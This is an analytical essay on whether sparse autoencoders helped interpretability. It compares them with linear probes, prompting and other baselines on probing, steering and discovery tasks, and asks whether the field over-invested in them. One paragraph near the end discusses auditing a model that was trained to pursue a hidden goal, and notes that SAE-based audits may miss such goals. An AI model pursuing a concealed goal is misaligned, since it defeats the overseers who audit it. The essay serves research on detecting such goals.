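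An ordinary linear probe can use every dimension of the activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. Smith and colleagues expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents to do this less, and so to work better on new kinds of prompt.

Instead, the ordinary probe generalized better than the probes on SAE latents. Each probe was scored by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. A probe on a single latent could not fit even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

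In another test, the team trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, this lowered the AUROC by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for new kinds of prompt.

Smith and colleagues could not say exactly what went wrong. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAE may have missed some of the directions involved. A sparse probe may also find latents for accidental patterns as easily as latents for harmful intent. In hindsight, the team was unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task, so the result is weak evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real features. That uncertainty matters much less to someone who just needs to detect harmful intent, because the ordinary probe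 worked better and took less compute.

### Probes on 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit SAEs badly, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player, to harder ones, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They built most of their SAE probes from the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

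They then imagined a practitioner who already had five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. For each dataset, the practitioner chose the method that did best on validation examples, and the researchers recorded its performance on separate test examples. They repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. The design avoids the easy mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to get the best test score.

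When there was plenty of good training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This was no great surprise, since an ordinary probe has little need of help when it has enough examples. SAEs seemed more likely to help in difficult conditions, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested four of them:

- Little data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
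- Unbalanced data: "yes" examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the total.
- Wrong labels: up to half of the training labels were flipped.
- Changed inputs: on eight datasets, the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of the first three conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression in the last. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", shows why. It scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase. The description was accurate for the English examples but gave no indication that the latent was limited to certain languages.

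Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an October 2024 report from Anthropic that SAE latents were slightly better than ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Anthropic's classifier used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they copied Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

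But Anthropic had treated the baseline in the same way, by taking the highest value of each dimension of the raw activations. This makes sense for latents, which are supposed to mean something individually, but single dimensions of an activation usually don't. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns which tokens to pay attention to:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

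Here $x_t$ is the activation on token $t$, $q$ sets how much weight each token gets, and $v$ is the direction that detects the concept. Adding this baseline reduced the SAE probes' share of wins to 8.7%. Each of these percentages represents about a dozen datasets or fewer, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern was typical of the project. Kantamneni and colleagues write that even in their own analysis, early conclusions in favour of SAEs did not hold once they used proper baselines.

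They say that probing is only a stand-in for usefulness in general, and that even a model's true features might be only mildly helpful for probing. Their study and Google DeepMind's are not fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

### Steering towards 500 concepts

Golden Gate Claude didn't show whether a simple instruction would have worked as well as turning up a latent. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two sizes of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it.

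For each concept, a method had to make the model bring it up while answering ordinary requests. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), for following the request ($r$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{\frac1c + \frac1r + \frac1f}$$

An answer with a zero on any of the three scores zero overall, so a method gains nothing by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in gibberish. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts in text. These are some of the average results:

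| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | not tested |
| Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
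| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting was more than five times as good as the SAE at steering. The SAE also steered worse than a direction that is very easy to compute, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It did steer better than a linear probe's direction.

Bad automated descriptions seem to explain part of the SAEs' poor results, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. When they used labelled examples to choose the latent, the AUROC for detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as that of a classifier that only counts words. But choosing the latent this way did not improve steering.

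Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe *Steering LLMs?* as a "partial rebuttal". They labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched a latent to a tag if the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active was a good predictor of whether the post had that tag. They dropped rare tags, along with latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored close to LoRA's result in *AxBench*, and about the same on several forums, but prompting still did better.

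The LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that their latents came close to prompting on the concept score alone, whereas randomly chosen Neuronpedia latents had been far behind. This is good evidence that an SAE contains some latents that steer well and that people couldn't identify them from Neuronpedia's descriptions. But because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, it doesn't show that someone with a particular concept in mind would find a latent for it. Their method also needs labelled text, which removes one of the main attractions of SAEs.

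They call steering "controlled damage" to the model and don't expect it to be much use in products. They value it more as a way to check whether a latent's label is right.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

SAEs did better when researchers didn't know in advance what they wanted to find. For example, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the main experiment. The SAE therefore helped to clean the data, although the linear probe outperformed it in that experiment.

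Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a latent for full stops scored 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. In CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent seemed to be active on bad grammar but often didn't match the labels. The researchers read the sentences where the two differed and found that many were ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 CoLA sentences.

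The objection is that simpler methods found the same faults. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it was also most active on punctuation. Logistic regression also picked out wrongly labelled CoLA sentences. But they thought of these checks only after the SAE results had suggested what to look for. It also helped that Neuronpedia already had pages describing the latents, and that an SAE can separate patterns in a dataset that a single probe mixes together. On the mislabelled CoLA sentences, the latent was also considerably more accurate about grammar than logistic regression, probably because the SAE had never trained on the wrong labels.

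SAEs have also helped researchers generate hypotheses about collections of text. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an earlier study by the same team that looked for what makes people click on a headline. The method has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of whole texts rather than single words.
2. Select the latents that best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe those latents, and treat each description as a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

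The team compared this with asking a language model for ideas, with older ways of finding topics and phrases, and with selecting dimensions of the embeddings directly. The SAE produced more hypotheses that passed a statistical test, and human raters found them more helpful. This is the clearest win over baselines among these cases, though it comes from researchers promoting their own method. The hypotheses are also about headlines, so they can be right even if the latents don't reflect how the embedding model works.

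Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used sparse latents to explain a model's behavior. Peng and colleagues describe an example in which the model wrote a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second. Intervention experiments supported this. The latents came from a method closely related to the SAE. The study is hard to compare with a baseline, because few other methods would have led researchers to look for a representation of "rabbit" at that point.

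Auditing a model for a hidden goal poses the same kind of problem. An auditor who suspects that developers have trained a model to pursue such a goal can't train a probe for it without knowing what it is, but she can look through the latents that are active when the model behaves oddly. Smith and colleagues counted auditing among a few "signs of life" for SAEs, and were most excited about using SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour. To show how much an SAE helps an auditor, researchers would have to compare auditors who have one with equally skilled auditors who have the same access to the model and its training data but no SAE.

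### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues think one distinction explains most of these results. In probing and steering, the researcher starts with a concept and wants to detect or produce it. In generating hypotheses or explaining a rhyme, the researcher is trying to find out what the concept is. They argue that SAEs are weak at the first kind of task and strong at the second, so the negative results should not discourage anyone from using SAEs for discovery. Their 2026 ICML paper is a position paper, a format for arguments rather than new experiments.

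They use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept will answer her question. For example, she knows what surprise is but may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

They give two reasons for the difference. First, when the concept is known, a probe can use the whole activation, while an SAE has already discarded some of it. Second, errors do less harm in discovery. Suppose a latent leads a researcher to hypothesize that headlines about protests get more clicks, but the latent is inactive on a third of such headlines. She can label the headlines for protest herself and test the hypothesis on her own labels, without using the latent. If the latent were used to detect protest headlines, it would miss a third of them.

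The distinction between known concepts and discovery fits most of the evidence. Harmful intent, the 113 datasets and the *AxBench* concepts were all known in advance, and simpler methods did better each time. The faulty datasets, the headlines and the rhyme were all cases of discovery. One exception is regular expressions (patterns used to search text), a known concept and one of the three successes that Kantamneni and colleagues list. When labelled data was scarce, switching off SAE latents worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing them. Jørgensen and Hansen's steering results are a partial exception too. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may also turn out to be useful for known concepts.

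A bigger weakness is that SAEs were not tested equally hard on the two groups of tasks. Probing and steering have obvious, well-developed alternatives to SAEs, and the early successes there disappeared once researchers built good baselines. Discovery has fewer established alternatives. Kantamneni and colleagues tried hard to find some in only one area, detecting faults in datasets, and there simpler methods could reproduce the discoveries. SAEs may therefore look better at discovery partly because fewer people have tried to beat them at it.

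In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues are wary of any general verdict and conclude that an SAE's usefulness depends on the goal, the baseline, the available labels and the rest of the system. For example, in one benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, a direction computed from the raw activations scored 84.5 and one from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the comparison can't show that the SAE itself caused the gap.

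Their practical advice is close to Peng and colleagues' view. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe to predict a known property, and trying directions in the raw activations before using an SAE to control a model's output. They see a stronger case for SAEs when one set of latents can help answer many questions, or when the aim is discovery.

### Three premises behind the early bet

Researchers who took up SAEs in 2023 could not have known about these results. The argument that their investment was reasonable has three premises:

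1. A method that might make models readable deserves effort before anyone has proved that it works.
2. The field's effort was in proportion to the method's promise.
3. Researchers could not have run cheap, informative tests much sooner.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because researchers would never develop a new method if they had to prove it before working on it. The early evidence about latents was encouraging, and the possible gain was large. Smith and colleagues write that the best justification for the large investment was the hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. But this premise supports working on any method with similar promise, so it doesn't establish how much of the field should have worked on SAEs.

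### Whether the effort was proportionate

Smith and colleagues speculate that by March 2025 the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. They put little weight on any one failure, because nobody knew which tasks suited the method. But they worried that SAEs had so rarely clearly beaten a baseline after so much work. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where SAEs did better.

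Concentrating on one method is also risky in itself. Suppose two methods each have a 20% chance of working, independently of each other, and half of the field is enough to find out about either. If everyone works on the first, the chance of ending up with a working method is 20%. If the field splits, the chance is

$$1 - (0.8 \times 0.8) = 36\%$$

The advantage disappears if half of the field is too few people to make a method work, but the alternatives to SAEs needed far fewer. Small teams later built fast versions of ICA (2026) and classical dictionary learning (2025), and both did about as well as SAEs on several measures. Nothing obvious prevented similar projects from starting earlier.

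Defenders of the investment can reply that new methods often perform worse than mature ones at first. Statisticians had been refining logistic regression for decades, while SAEs for language models were barely a year old. An early defeat may therefore reflect a method's age more than its potential. Smith and colleagues partly concede this, saying it is extremely hard to tell fundamental faults from fixable ones.

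A young method should be catching up, though. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on their probing tasks. The newer types did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year of work on reconstruction had brought little or no measurable progress on probing. Progress was clearer on absorption, where Smith and colleagues praise Matryoshka SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen's work suggests that some of the remaining gains would come from choosing latents better.

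Others disagree that the field put too much into SAEs. Peng and colleagues call them underexplored as tools for discovery, which implies that researchers put much of their effort into the wrong tasks, not that they put in too much. agarriga, who called the later loss of interest an overcorrection, also thinks the method still has promise. These views are compatible with a narrower criticism, that too many people in 2024 spent too long improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Smith and colleagues make that criticism, and advise researchers who continue to work on SAEs to concentrate on the method's known faults and on why it fails at practical tasks.

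### Whether the tests could have come sooner

The third premise is the weakest. Linear probes and many labelled datasets, such as CoLA from 2019, were far older than SAEs. In 2023, a team that included Nanda published a way to test whether a few neurons were enough to detect a concept, and Smith and colleagues followed a similar procedure for SAE latents two years later. By February 2024, anyone could have downloaded Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small and compared their latents with an ordinary probe.

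It would not have cost much either. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each synthetic training text, so the 144 texts for each of 500 concepts cost less than $5 in total. They generated the texts with a language model from July 2024, so a team working earlier might have paid more or used existing datasets instead.

In the comparison of eight types, the original type of SAE did about as well at probing as its successors, which weakens the defence that anyone could have blamed an early failure on shrinkage. A stronger defence is that critics would have blamed the small models. GPT-2 Small may not represent concepts such as harmful intent well enough for a fair test, and few public SAEs existed for larger models until Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in the summer of 2024. The three big comparisons in early 2025 that produced evidence against SAEs all used Gemma Scope, which was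 one of the field's largest investments in SAEs.

Researchers did make some baseline comparisons. Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs with a labelled dictionary in May 2024, and Anthropic tested its classifiers that October. Still, 15 months passed between Anthropic's paper on its one-layer model and *AxBench*. Before researchers spent most of a year on reconstruction, a few easy tests in early 2024 could have given them reason to suspect that readable latents might not be useful, though such tests would not have settled the question.

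### Pursuing a method and relying on it

Pursuing SAEs as a promising method was reasonable in late 2023 and probably for some months afterward. It became harder to defend as more people took up the method while practical tests remained rare. Even then, a researcher could sensibly keep working on SAEs to find out whether their faults were fixable, as long as she didn't treat the size of the effort as evidence that they worked.

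The field did not have the evidence it needed to rely on latents, but some uses require very little reliance. When Smith and colleagues found the question-mark latent, they could open the two datasets and see that only one contained questions. If the latent had misled them, they would have lost a few minutes.

An alarm for harmful requests offers no such protection, because nobody reads the prompts it lets through. An audit offers partial protection. If a latent leads an auditor to a hidden goal, she can confirm it by testing the model's behaviour. But if she finds nothing suspicious, the SAE may have missed one.
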